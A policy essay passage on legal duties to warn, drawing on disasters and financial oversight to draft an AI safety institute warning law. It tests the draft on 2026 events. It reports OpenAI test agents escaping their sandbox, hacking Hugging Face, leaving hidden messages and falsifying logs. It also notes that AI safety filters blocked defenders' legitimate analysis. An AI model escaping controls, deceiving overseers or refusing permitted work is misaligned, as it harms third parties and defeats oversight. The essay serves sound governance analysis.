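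The regional government blamed the river authority for sending no message about the ravine between 16:13 and 18:43. That gap mattered, because a red warning for rain doesn't identify which ravine will flood. But the committee took almost an hour and a half to send an alert after the 18:43 message. The morning's warning had also been clear enough for others to act on, and the University of Valencia had already cancelled its classes the evening before because of the forecasts.

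A judge in Catarroja, one of the flooded towns, opened a criminal inquiry and in March 2025 named two former regional officials as suspects in negligent homicide: Salomé Pradas, the minister responsible for emergencies, and Emilio Argüeso, Pradas's deputy for emergencies. Both have denied responsibility. The judge described the phone alert as late and wrong in its content, and concluded that most of the deaths had come before it. Mazón, whom only a higher court could investigate because he held a seat in the regional parliament, announced his resignation as president on 3 November 2025. At the end of that year the case was still under investigation, and no one had been tried.

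The legal weakness was that AEMET's red warning did not oblige the region to act by a particular time. An act-or-explain rule on a timescale that suits a flood could have required the region to send a phone alert within an hour of a red warning or record its reasons for waiting. The rule would not have given the committee information about the ravine, but a senior official would have had to decide before nine in the morning and defend that decision as the day went on.

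### The Ahr valley and Texas

The response to warnings also failed in Germany's Ahr valley on 14 July 2021. By mid-afternoon the state's forecasters expected the river to pass five metres at the village of Altenahr, where the previous record was about 3.7 metres. They briefly lowered their estimate early in the evening, which may have reassured officials. The district authority, which was responsible for evacuation, did not tell people living within 50 metres of the river to leave until shortly after 23:00, when villages upstream were already under water. About 135 people died in the valley. In April 2024 prosecutors closed their investigation of the district's chief administrator, partly because they could not prove that an earlier order would have saved lives.

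That problem of proof is a good reason to make responding to a warning a legal duty. A prosecutor who can't show that a timely response would have saved a particular person could still show that an official missed a one-hour deadline.

The flood in Kerr County, Texas, on 4 July 2025 was different because the National Weather Service could send warnings directly to phones. It did so at 1:14 in the morning and issued its most urgent grade of flood warning at 4:03. The county sent no evacuation message of its own through the federal alert system. At 4:22 a firefighter asked for a local phone alert, and the dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. Some residents received the local alert about an hour later.

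More than 130 people died in the Texas floods, including 27 campers and counsellors at one summer camp. The warning went directly to people's phones, so the county could not delay it, but the warning could not wake people whose phones were off or had no signal. Sirens might have woken them, and that September Texas passed a law to put sirens in flood-prone areas. The case supports letting a warning agency alert people at risk directly while still requiring local officials to act.

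### What AI developers would have to do

An AI developer can do more about a dangerous model than anyone else. It can delay a release, repair a safeguard, cut off a customer or switch off a feature for everyone, sometimes within minutes. Like King's bankers, however, it loses revenue by acting, while other people would bear most of the harm if it did not.

Act or explain is weaker against a company than against a ministry, because a minister has to face parliament, while a developer may prefer a day of bad publicity to withdrawing its best product. The procedure has also been slow. The European Commission observed in its *Effect Analysis* (2017) that the Board mainly used its warnings and recommendations for guidance and comparison, where depth matters more than speed. Finland's case took more than six years, long enough for frontier developers to replace their models several times.

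The duty would still be worth having if the deadline were short, say 24 hours for an immediate threat to life and a week for other dangers. A senior executive should sign the answer, and the law should penalize failing to reply or giving false information. A written justification also creates evidence that a court could use, for example if the company writes that thieves could not have copied a model but its own logs show that they did.

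For the gravest dangers, somebody must be able to order the developer to act. That power should probably belong to a minister or a regulator, because an institute that could shut down products would be sued over many of its warnings. Whenever the institute finds a developer's explanation inadequate, the law could require the minister or regulator to decide within a fixed time whether to issue an order. Article 17 provides only for telling other institutions about the failure.

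### What infrastructure operators and ministries would have to do

Hospitals, power companies and laboratories that sell genetic material did not create the danger and may never have heard of the AI model, so they need to be told what to do more than they need an analysis. A useful precedent is a 2021 directive in which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian federal agencies to repair software flaws on a published list by set dates, usually within two weeks for recent flaws. CISA could only urge private companies to do the same. An AI law could extend a similar duty to operators of essential services.

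The law should let operators explain why they haven't made a repair, because a rushed repair can do harm. A hospital that updates a scanner's software without testing the update may stop the scanner from working. In such cases the operator could report an alternative precaution, such as disconnecting the scanner from the internet. The law should also exempt very small operators from reporting, because a village clinic's only technician might otherwise spend time on forms instead of the repair.

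Cloud companies and software suppliers know who their customers are, so a law could give them a relay duty like NHK's. They would have to pass an official AI warning to affected customers, unaltered, within a few hours, which would cost little if delivery were automatic. As Izu Oshima showed, they should send the warning to somebody on duty and ask for an acknowledgement, so that they can telephone anyone who doesn't reply.

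The Danish warning is the best starting point for ministries. A health ministry warned that an AI model can help someone make a dangerous virus may need time to find out which laboratories check their orders. It should have to report within, say, two weeks on what it has examined and decided, and again at intervals until the institute closes the matter. The first report could be confidential. If a measure needs a new law, the ministry should have to adopt the best interim measure it can, and the lack of that law should still count against the ministry until it is passed.

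Each warning should also name one body that must make the first decision. In Valencia, the weather agency, the river authority and the regional government each had part of the information, and the argument about who should have done what began after people had died. A warning about an AI model could easily go to a digital ministry, a health ministry and a security service, and each could expect another to act.

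### Whether there is anything to recommend

Flood warnings work because people can move to higher ground. Against some AI dangers, nobody has a comparable way to protect themselves, which limits what any duty to respond can achieve.

Stolen weights are the hardest case. The developer can't recall the copies, just as it can't recall a model it has published for anyone to download. If such a model turns out to be good at attacking computers, the only protection is for possible victims to repair known flaws, keep offline copies of their data and watch for intruders. Those steps are useful, but many organisations should have taken them already, and a warning that repeats general advice will change little.

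Other dangers have specific remedies. If a model used in office software starts evading its controls, customers can remove its access to payments and passwords until the developer has fixed it. If a model can help design a dangerous virus, laboratories that sell genetic material can check certain orders by hand. If criminals use AI to imitate relatives' voices on the phone, families can agree on a password. This last case is one of the few where warning the whole public would plainly help.

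An AI law could therefore require every public warning to name at least one action its readers can take, and by when. If the institute can't think of one, it should still warn the ministries and developers that might, and ask them to report on possible remedies. It should do so early, because finding a remedy may take months. Warnings that name no action tend to resemble the general warning of September 2022, which asked everyone to prepare but left no way to tell whether anybody did.

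A warning must also tell people to do the right thing. Valencia's alert told people to stay off the roads, when many needed to go upstairs. An AI institute could make a similar mistake by telling every customer to switch off a model that some hospitals rely on to read scans. It could reduce that risk by agreeing likely instructions in advance with hospitals, cloud companies and developers, and rehearsing them once a year. Through rehearsals, the institute would also learn before an attack how long a developer needs to withdraw a model.

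## Holding the agency to account for its warnings

An agency can fail by warning too late, raising a false alarm, or telling people they are safe when they aren't. Afterwards, victims can sue, prosecutors can bring charges, legislators can summon the agency's head, and a review team can work out what went wrong. An AI safety institute would not be served very well by either the American approach, in which courts have mostly kept out of disputes over weather warnings, or the Italian one, in which courts have sentenced officials to prison.

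### Why Americans can rarely sue over a forecast

Nobody can sue the US federal government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for lawsuits over many injuries that careless federal employees cause. But the U.S. Code's *§ 2680. Exceptions* excludes several kinds of claims, and two of these exceptions cover nearly every complaint about a forecast.

The discretionary-function exception bars claims over choices that the law leaves to officials, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". It stops judges from using damages awards to remake policy decisions, such as how much to spend on radar. The misrepresentation exception bars claims arising from false statements, and courts apply it to careless mistakes as well as lies. A wrong forecast can fall under both. If the agency issued no warning, there may be no false statement, but the discretionary-function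 exception still applies. The Justice Department's *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States* cites a 2001 ruling in which that exception protected the National Weather Service after it failed to warn of riptides.

The leading case began on 21 November 1980, when two lobster boats, the *Fairwind* and the *Sea Fever*, left Hyannis, Massachusetts, for Georges Bank. The First Circuit's appeal judgment, *Brown v. United States* (1986), gives the facts. The Weather Service predicted good weather all that day. At five the next morning it warned of winds of 30 to 40 knots, but the boats were already in them and couldn't turn back. By late morning the forecast was for 40 to 50 knots, while the *Sea Fever* faced winds of more than 70 knots and waves of 30 to 40 feet. The *Fairwind* pitched end over end and sank, killing three of its four crew, and the *Sea Fever* lost a man overboard.

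A government weather buoy on Georges Bank that should have helped the forecasters had been damaged that summer, apparently by a passing ship. By September its wind readings were erratic, and the national centre stopped passing them on. Two possible replacements had broken loose and drifted away. The dead men's families argued that accurate readings would have led to a warning in time for the boats to get home. The trial judge agreed and awarded $1.25 million (Klein, 2003, *Someone to Blame*).

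The First Circuit reversed the award. It assumed that leaving the buoy unrepaired had been unreasonable but held that the government was immune anyway. It reasoned that if a court could fault the agency over one buoy, it could also demand more buoys, better computers or more staff, and those choices belong to Congress and the agency. The families relied on a 1955 Supreme Court ruling that the government had to take due care to keep an advertised lighthouse working. The appeal judges replied that the Weather Service had never told sailors the buoy was supplying wind data, and had offered only a prediction, which is often wrong.

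The judges also feared that liability would reduce the service. An official who could afford only one of three needed buoys might place none, since the agency could be sued over a partial service but not for providing no service. The argument is serious, and it would also apply to an AI institute deciding whether to test a model it could examine only briefly.

The court's ruling on disclosure is harder to accept as a model. The families complained that nobody had told mariners about the missing data, but the court held that the agency also had discretion over whether to disclose the basis of a forecast. By that reasoning, an institute that lost access to a company's newest model could keep publishing assessments without mentioning the loss. An AI law should require every assessment to list what the testers could not examine.

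A firm duty to warn could also weaken the immunity. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a polio vaccine, the Supreme Court held that the discretionary-function exception doesn't protect an official who disobeys a specific legal instruction, because the official has no choice to make. The weather statute of 1890 contains no such instruction about any particular storm, but an AI law would contain one if it required an institute to warn within seven days of a certain test result. Claimants would still have to overcome the misrepresentation exception and show that a private person would be liable in similar circumstances. Legislators should specify in the law whether the institute can be sued, so that the question isn't left for a court to decide after the first disaster.

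### What was said in L'Aquila

In the first months of 2009, hundreds of small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. On 30 March one reached magnitude 4.1. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, ordered experts from the Major Risks Commission, which advises the department, to meet in the city the next day. According to the indictment, which the Tribunale di L'Aquila reproduced in its judgment, the meeting's stated aim was to give citizens all the information scientists had about the tremors.

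Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, made the most damaging statement before the meeting began. He told a television interviewer that "the scientific community assures me that the situation is good" because the tremors were continuously discharging energy. Oskin reports in *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* that earthquake experts later said this was invalid. The experts at the meeting reportedly concluded that a series of small tremors did not make a large earthquake more likely and that no action was needed.

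Six days later, in the early hours of 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people. Relatives said some victims would normally have taken precautions after a tremor, such as sleeping outdoors, but had stayed inside because of the official reassurance.

On 22 October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. In 943 pages of reasoning, he criticised the defendants' "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" that Bertolaso had ordered, according to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*. In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that many citizens waiting outside the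 courtroom shouted "shame". Italy's highest court confirmed the experts' acquittal on 20 November 2015, as INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court* records, and De Bernardinis's conviction stood.

The L'Aquila prosecution was over what officials and experts had told frightened people. Many commentators called it a trial of science for failing to predict an earthquake, but Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* points out that the trial documents don't support that. In the end, the courts punished one official for a reassurance that had no scientific basis.

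The families' civil claims show how poorly suited courts can be to such a case. Civil courts faulted victims for staying indoors, even though the criminal courts had sentenced a man for persuading people to do so. In 2022 a L'Aquila court assigned victims 30% of the blame for the deaths in one collapsed building because they had not gone out into the street once the tremors started. *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (L'Indipendente, 2024) reported that families of students who died lost their claim for compensation in July 2024. *Sentenza choc terremoto L'Aquila* (Il Sussidiario) reported that the appeal court cleared the Prime Minister's office over seven students' deaths and upheld a finding that staying indoors had been "incautious conduct".

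### Whether liability makes experts overwarn or fall silent

Italian officials can also go to prison for saying too little. In 1998 landslides killed 159 people in and around Sarno, near Naples. Fifteen years later the mayor received a five-year sentence for failing to order an evacuation, according to *The dark side of risk and crisis communication* (Scolobig, 2015). A lower court had earlier acquitted him, but the highest court annulled the acquittal, holding that caution "must be the greatest" when nobody knows a hazard's basic characteristics. *Between Necessity and Legal Responsibility* (2021), a legal study of earthquake warning systems, criticises that passage. Because so little is known about the hazard from AI, almost any AI disaster would count as foreseeable under the court's standard, and every decision not to warn could become a criminal case.

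Officials who face such a risk can protect themselves by warning more often. *The legal status of Uncertainty* (Altamura, Ferraris and colleagues, 2011) argues that Italy's flood forecasters did this during a long trial over a missed storm that hit Vibo Valentia in 2006. The paper counts an alert as false if no rain gauge recorded 50 millimetres in an hour.

| Year | Alerts | Events | False alerts |
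|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 54 | 34 | 37% |
| 2007 | 49 | 9 | 82% |
| 2008 | 80 | 24 | 70% |
| 2009 | 131 | 46 | 65% |

The number of alerts more than doubled, but the figures are weak evidence that the trial was responsible. Italy's regions had been issuing their own alerts only since September 2005, so they were still learning, and Altamura and colleagues accept that four years of data are too few. The share of alerts that were false also fell after 2007. A false alarm share of 65% is not necessarily too high, since an agency that weighs costs and losses correctly can have an even higher one.

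Better evidence comes from what officials said after the L'Aquila convictions. On 31 January 2013, after a week of tremors in Garfagnana, Tuscany, one mayor evacuated a town centre. The alarm spread, and thousands of people spent the night in cars or school shelters, but no large earthquake came. The head of Civil Protection blamed the L'Aquila sentence. His spokeswoman told the BBC that scientists who put a risk between zero and 40% would now report 40%, even if they thought it was closer to zero (*Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?*, 2013).

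Other experts stop talking. Klein reports that lawyers advised the Illinois State Water Survey, a state research agency, to "stay away" from weather predictions. Scolobig adds that people who fear blame may not report mistakes and near misses that nobody else has noticed, so their organisations can't learn from them.

Supporters of liability can reply that honest experts had less to fear from L'Aquila than they thought. The six who gave technical advice were cleared on appeal. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey called that outcome appropriate, because the scientists' analysis had been technically correct and De Bernardinis had made the public statements that played down the risk. An expert can avoid De Bernardinis's mistake by giving the probability and admitting what nobody knows. Lawyers who bring negligence claims also argue that the prospect of paying damages makes professionals more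 careful, which is a reasonable argument for penalizing failures such as leaving instruments broken for months.

But the experts waited two years for an acquittal and another year for the highest court to confirm it, and a scientist deciding whether to advise a government will remember the six-year sentences. Fear of prosecution also pushes warners mostly towards warning too often, because prosecutors look for someone to charge after a deadly flood, as they did in Valencia, but hardly ever after a needless evacuation. Prison is a reasonable penalty for a warner who lies or hides evidence, but using it to punish poor judgement will probably produce more bad warnings than it prevents.

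### Signatures, hearings and minutes

Legislators can question an agency before anything has gone wrong, which courts seldom do. The Dodd-Frank Act requires each of the ten voting members of the Financial Stability Oversight Council to send Congress a signed statement with the Council's annual report. Each member must either state that they believe the government and private sector are taking all reasonable steps to ensure financial stability, or explain what more needs to be done.

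This looks like a strong device because a regulator who signs the first version shortly before a crash will have to explain the signature. In practice, members have avoided that risk by signing a shared text. In several of the Council's reports, that text called for more action, but mainly to carry out the report's own recommendations and keep enforcing existing law. No member had to vouch for the financial system or point to a danger that colleagues had overlooked.

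The Chair of the Systemic Risk Board, who is also president of the European Central Bank, must answer to the European Parliament in person. Under Article 19 of the European Union's regulation, the Parliament's economic committee invites the Chair to a public hearing at least once a year, and more often during widespread financial distress. This hearing must be separate from the one on interest rates, so that questions about monetary policy don't take up the time. The Board must also answer the Parliament's written and oral questions without undue delay.

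The committee's leaders can ask about unpublished warnings in their confidential talks with the Chair, but they may not know what to ask, and they can't tell voters what they learn. The Board's proceedings are also confidential, and any account it publishes must not identify individual members. A governor who argued against a warning that later proved right therefore never has to defend that position in public.

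The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee works more openly. By law, the Bank must publish a record of each committee meeting within six weeks, with the committee's decisions, including decisions to take no action, and a summary of its reasons. A reader can therefore follow a concern from one quarter to the next and see when the committee considered acting and chose to wait. The committee can withhold information if publishing it would be against the public interest.

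### Reviews after the event

Reviews go into more detail than hearings, and reviewers can look for causes without having to blame anyone. After major disasters, the National Weather Service can send a team to interview forecasters, local officials and survivors, and it publishes the results as a service assessment. In the spring of 2012, after the assessment of the Joplin tornado, forecasters in Kansas and Missouri began testing warnings that described the damage to expect. However, the agency chooses which events to assess and usually draws most of the team from its own staff.

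The International Health Regulations also require the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, to review periodically how the Regulations are working. The Director-General can convene a committee of outside experts to advise. Such committees examined the 2009 influenza pandemic, the West African Ebola epidemic and COVID-19. The Director-General appoints their members, which is awkward when they are reviewing the Director-General's own decisions. Fineberg's committee on the influenza pandemic criticised WHO anyway, so the greater weakness may be that governments are slow to act on the recommendations. In 2011 the committee recommended an emergency fund of at least $100 million. Governments created one in 2015, after thousands of people had died of Ebola.

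The most useful model for AI is probably the International Monetary Fund's examination of its own failure to foresee the financial crisis. The Fund's Independent Evaluation Office reports to the Fund's governing board, not its management. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), the office reviewed the Fund's work from 2004 to 2007. It found that the Fund had given few clear warnings and that its main message had been optimistic. The Fund had even praised American and British financial practices that later contributed to the crisis.

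The evaluators put much of this down to how people at the Fund thought and worked:

- Economists shared a belief that large, rich countries with sophisticated markets were unlikely to have a major financial crisis.
- They deferred to the authorities in those countries, whose central banks had many well-qualified experts.
- They relied on economic models that left out most of the financial system.
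- Departments worked separately, so nobody combined the warning signs that each had seen.
- Some staff feared that challenging the prevailing view, or a powerful member government, would damage their careers.

Missing data had played a part, but the evaluators thought the Fund had also used the data it had poorly. Even a 2005 warning from its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, about risks in the financial system had little influence on its work. No court would have established this failure, because holding a common opinion is not negligence. An AI institute could easily develop the same habits. Many of its staff will have worked for the developers, or hope to, and will share their assumptions about which dangers are realistic.

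### What suits an AI institute

Courts are poorly placed to judge whether an AI warning was right. The evidence may include a company's secrets or instructions for making a weapon, and a judge would have few comparable cases. But a judge can easily tell whether the institute missed a deadline. American courts can already order a federal agency to take a required action that it has unreasonably delayed. An AI law could allow the same remedy but exclude damages, so that a court could order the institute to make an overdue decision but not dictate what it decides. The law would need to specify who could sue, perhaps a state's attorney general, because few others would know that a decision was due.

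Staff also need protection for honest mistakes. American federal employees mostly have it, because the government takes their place as defendant when someone sues over their official work. The exception for misrepresentation also covers libel and interference with contracts, so a developer that lost customers through a mistaken warning would struggle to get damages from the government. Several American bills rely on outside verifiers, who have no such immunity by default. Good-faith immunity should cover them too, for warnings and for decisions not to warn. It should not cover anyone who knowingly misstates a result, hides evidence or reassures the public without a basis. A developer hurt by a false alarm should get a prompt public correction instead of money.

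Signed statements would be worth requiring only if the law stopped members from jointly signing a vague text. The institute's director could sign one for each frontier model, stating whether any test result had met the trigger for a warning, what the institute did about it, and what it could not test. A knowingly false statement would be an offence. A developer might quote "no result met the trigger" in its advertising, and the public might take it to mean that the model was safe. The statement should therefore go to a legislative committee first, and any published version should include the list of what the institute could not test.

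A log of decisions not to warn would fill the gap that the Systemic Risk Board's secrecy leaves. Each entry would give the date, the evidence, the people who decided, any dissent and the new facts that would change the decision. A test result above the published figure should open an entry automatically, so that officials can't avoid the log by never formally deciding anything. An inspector with security clearance could read the log at any time and tell a committee of legislators about entries that looked wrong. California's exemption of incident reports from public records requests would be less troubling if somebody outside the agency had such access.

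People write less candidly when they expect a lawyer to quote them in court. American aviation law addresses this by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from evidence in civil suits for damages. The same rule should apply to the institute's log and to reviews of its work, but courts should still be able to use the underlying test results.

Most of the log should eventually become public. The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. It began after 1993, when most committee members learned that staff had been keeping transcripts. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares the discussions before and after this change. Less experienced members came better prepared once they knew outsiders would read the transcripts, but also became more reluctant to depart from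 the prevailing view. Hansen, McMahon and Prat judged the overall effect positive. For AI, two years would probably be long enough, because developers replace their models quickly. Working instructions for weapons would have to stay secret for longer, and the inspector, not the institute, should approve each extension.

Reviews are the best fit, because a team with security clearance can study secret evidence and publish its conclusions without the dangerous details. The law should require a review after any serious AI incident, whether or not the institute had warned of it, and after any costly false alarm. It should also require one every few years even if nothing has happened, since the Fund's bad habits formed in calm years. The institute should not choose the reviewers, and it should have to reply to each recommendation within a fixed time.

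The reviewers need their own statute. An executive order created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private experts. In 2024 the board published a blunt account of how Chinese hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating how hackers had got into American telephone networks.

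## A draft AI warning mandate, tested on two events of 2026

A law requiring an AI safety institute to warn could be short. Each of the seven clauses below covers one step, and most of their parts come from existing laws on warnings about storms, diseases, drinking water and banks.

1. Duty: The Institute must issue a warning when it finds a significant risk from stolen model weights, AI help with weapons of mass destruction, AI attacks on computers, or a model outside its developer's control. It may warn of any other danger from AI. Model: Japan's Meteorological Service Act.
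2. Decision-maker: The Director decides whether to warn and may not take instructions from ministers or developers. The Director must record a yes or no within seven days of a notification, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and must decide again every 30 days until the Institute closes the matter. Models: the European Systemic Risk Board's regulation for independence, and the American law on lead in drinking water for deadlines.
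3. Trigger: An event is notifiable if any of the following applies. Models: Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, and the Basel Committee's credit rule for the published figure.
   - It is on the list of events that are always notifiable: the theft of a frontier model's weights, a model's spread to or takeover of an outside computer, a released model's help with a weapon of mass destruction, or a model's deception of its monitors outside a test designed to provoke it.
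   - A model scores above the Institute's published figure in a test of a dangerous ability. The Institute must then warn or publish its reasons for not warning.
   - The answer to at least two of the four questions (is it serious, is it unusual, could it spread, is outside help needed) is yes.
4. Evidence: A developer must notify the Institute within 24 hours after anyone responsible for safety there becomes aware of a notifiable event. Cloud companies, outside testers and companies that host AI models must do the same when they see serious signs of one. Developers must answer the Institute's questions within 24 hours. The Director may order a developer to hand over records or give access to a model, after stating the reasons in writing. Models: the Health Regulations, and the subpoena power of the US Office of Financial Research.
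5. Addressees: The Institute first warns, in confidence, those who can reduce the danger. The developer must warn affected customers, and if it has not done so within 24 hours, the Institute must. Each warning becomes public after 30 days, without details that would help an attacker, unless an outside inspector agrees to another 30. Models: the Systemic Risk Board for confidentiality, and the lead law for the fallback.
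6. Response: Every warning names at least one action, who should take it and by when. A developer must act or explain, over a senior executive's signature, within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger and within a week otherwise. Ministries have two weeks. If the Institute rejects a developer's explanation, the minister has three days to decide whether to issue an order. Models: the Systemic Risk Board and Denmark's Systemic Risk Council.
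7. Accountability: The Institute logs each decision not to warn, with the evidence and any dissent, and the inspector can read the log at any time. A court may order the Institute to make an overdue decision but may not award damages for a wrong one. Outside reviewers examine every serious incident. Models: the Bank of England's published records and the International Monetary Fund's independent evaluators.

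### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and confined them to an isolated environment. The agents got out, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counted more than 17,000 recorded actions and reported no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

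Most of the dates below come from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarizes a talk that OpenAI staff gave at a security conference in August. The dates of the attack on Hugging Face come from Fortune (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7–8 May | OpenAI starts training an experimental model, and an agent attacks an internal service without success |
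| 26 May | Agents get indirect access to the internet for the first time |
| 26 June | Agents take control of the internal service |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI cuts off their access and repairs the flaw they used |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to leave each other messages |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
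| 19 July | OpenAI discovers the wider attack on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI learns from Hugging Face that both attacks were part of one incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed what its agents had done only after someone notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

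After OpenAI's disclosure, Singapore's communications and media regulator sent its sector an advisory, IMDA's *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository*, which recommended steps such as logging every action an agent takes. In the United States, *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (Paganini, 2026) reported that the cybersecurity agency CISA had added three flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. *CISA Adds Linux Kernel + JFrog Artifactory CVEs to KEV* (Hayes, 2026) connects two of the three with OpenAI's agents and dates the listing to 27 August. The listing came 37 days after OpenAI's disclosure and seems to have been the first federal alert arising from the incident.

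A deputy director of California's emergency office, which administers the state's reporting law, testified on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured, and the law excludes behaviour during safety evaluations. The law could arguably have applied anyway, because the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. It covers dangerous deception of a developer unless the test was designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deceit. But the deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk, and the state evidently did not think it had.

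Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that bill. It has since asked California to strengthen the law that passed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California's attorney general was still able to sue OpenAI in November over the lack of safeguards. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) details the claim.

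### What the draft would have required in July

Under the draft, OpenAI would probably have had to notify the institute by 5 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

| Who | Duty | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Notify the institute that agents had taken over an internal service | 5 July |
| Institute | Decide whether to warn about that event | 12 July |
| Hugging Face | Notify the institute of the intrusion | About 14 July |
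| Frontier developers, if asked | Say whether their agents could be responsible | About 15 July |
| OpenAI | Notify the institute that its agents had controlled another company's computers | 21 July |
| Institute | Decide whether to warn about the intrusion | About 21 July |
| OpenAI | Act on any warning or explain why not | A week after the warning |

The date of 5 July depends on a judgement. The draft's list does not cover agents taking over a computer that belonged to OpenAI, so the company would have had to use the four questions. The event was unusual because a safeguard had failed. It could also spread, because agents were using messages left by earlier agents, so switching off one model did not remove the problem. These two yes answers make the event notifiable. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that nothing could spread any more because it had deleted the messages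 on 4 July.

A better draft would remove the doubt by adding to the list any event in which a model gets access that its developer had tried to deny it. The exception should cover only what a test asks a model to do, since OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, but not to leave the test environment.

The draft gives no clear answer for the irregular activity that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting in May. One failed attack on an internal service would probably count only as unusual, so the company would only have had to keep a record of its four answers and reassess. A second "yes" became more plausible when agents reached the internet on 26 May, but the duty to notify depends on when the responsible staff knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the agents'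 behaviour. Other developers using similar training methods would have had good reason to want an early report.

A notification on 5 July might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI would have described a problem it thought it had fixed, and a busy institute could reasonably have filed the report and waited. The institute could have helped most by asking what stopped the agents from communicating again, since three days later they had found another way to do so.

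The institute's own seven-day deadline is also too long. Counted from 5 July, it falls on 12 July, when the attack was well under way. The 24-hour limit applies only when lives are in danger, and none were here. That limit should also apply when a model is attacking someone's computers or has recently escaped its developer's controls.

The draft would have been more useful after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Because Hugging Face hosts models, it would have had to notify the institute by about 14 July, and the institute could have asked every frontier developer to check its own records. OpenAI might have honestly but wrongly answered that it was not involved. When it read about the attack on 16 July, it asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was affected, and still took four days to realise that it was responsible. But an institute with both companies' logs could have compared them. The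 agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, so identifying the source even a few days earlier would have helped.

Other companies also lacked details they could act on. OT-ISAC, an industry body that shares security information, noted in its 24 July advisory, *Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), that nobody had yet disclosed which software the agents had exploited. Under the draft, the institute could have had that information since 5 July and shared it in confidence with other users of the software.

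Hugging Face's account gives an example of the specific advice the response clause asks for. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked requests containing the attackers' commands. The staff had to use a model they could run on their own computers, and advised other companies to have one ready before an attack.

### Mythos, a danger announced before any harm

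In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. It also reports that defenders such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a private version to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

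The government's response was less steady. In early June the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month.

None of the state reporting laws would have required Anthropic to tell anyone about Mythos in April, because an ability that has not yet hurt anybody is not an incident under those laws. The draft would have required Anthropic to notify the institute by 2 March if the institute had already published a threshold for cyber abilities and the company's testers had recorded a score above it on 1 March. The Director would then have had to decide by 9 March. If the Director had warned software makers and infrastructure operators in confidence that day,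 the warning would have become public on 8 April unless the inspector had agreed to a delay.

The action to recommend is also clear: find and repair the weaknesses before criminals get a similar model. Anthropic arranged much of this voluntarily, so the draft would have changed little of what it did. The draft would matter more for a developer that preferred to say nothing. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that after the events of June, executives who find a dangerous ability might hesitate to approach the government unless a law requires it.

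Choosing the figure is much harder. If the institute measures a model against what attackers could do with no AI at all, every leading model will soon exceed the figure, and the institute will be warning about each release. If it measures the model against existing models, a series of small improvements could make attackers far more capable without any one model triggering a warning. The institute would probably need both measurements, with the comparison to existing models used for urgent warnings and the comparison to no AI used for a regular report on how far the danger had grown.

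The draft also does not specify how many people to tell. Software makers could use Mythos to repair their products, but anyone with the same access could have used it to attack those products. Each additional company warned early can protect its customers sooner but could also leak the information. An institute would have to begin with the makers of the most widely used software and decide case by case how far to go beyond them.

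The draft also doesn't settle when a minister should ban a model. The June ban was a response to a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common in many openly available models. If that is right, the ban removed only one of many sources of danger, and it kept defenders from using the model. Under the draft, the minister would have had the institute's finding and the developer's signed reply before deciding. Having both would make a hasty decision easier to criticise, but wouldn't guarantee a better one.

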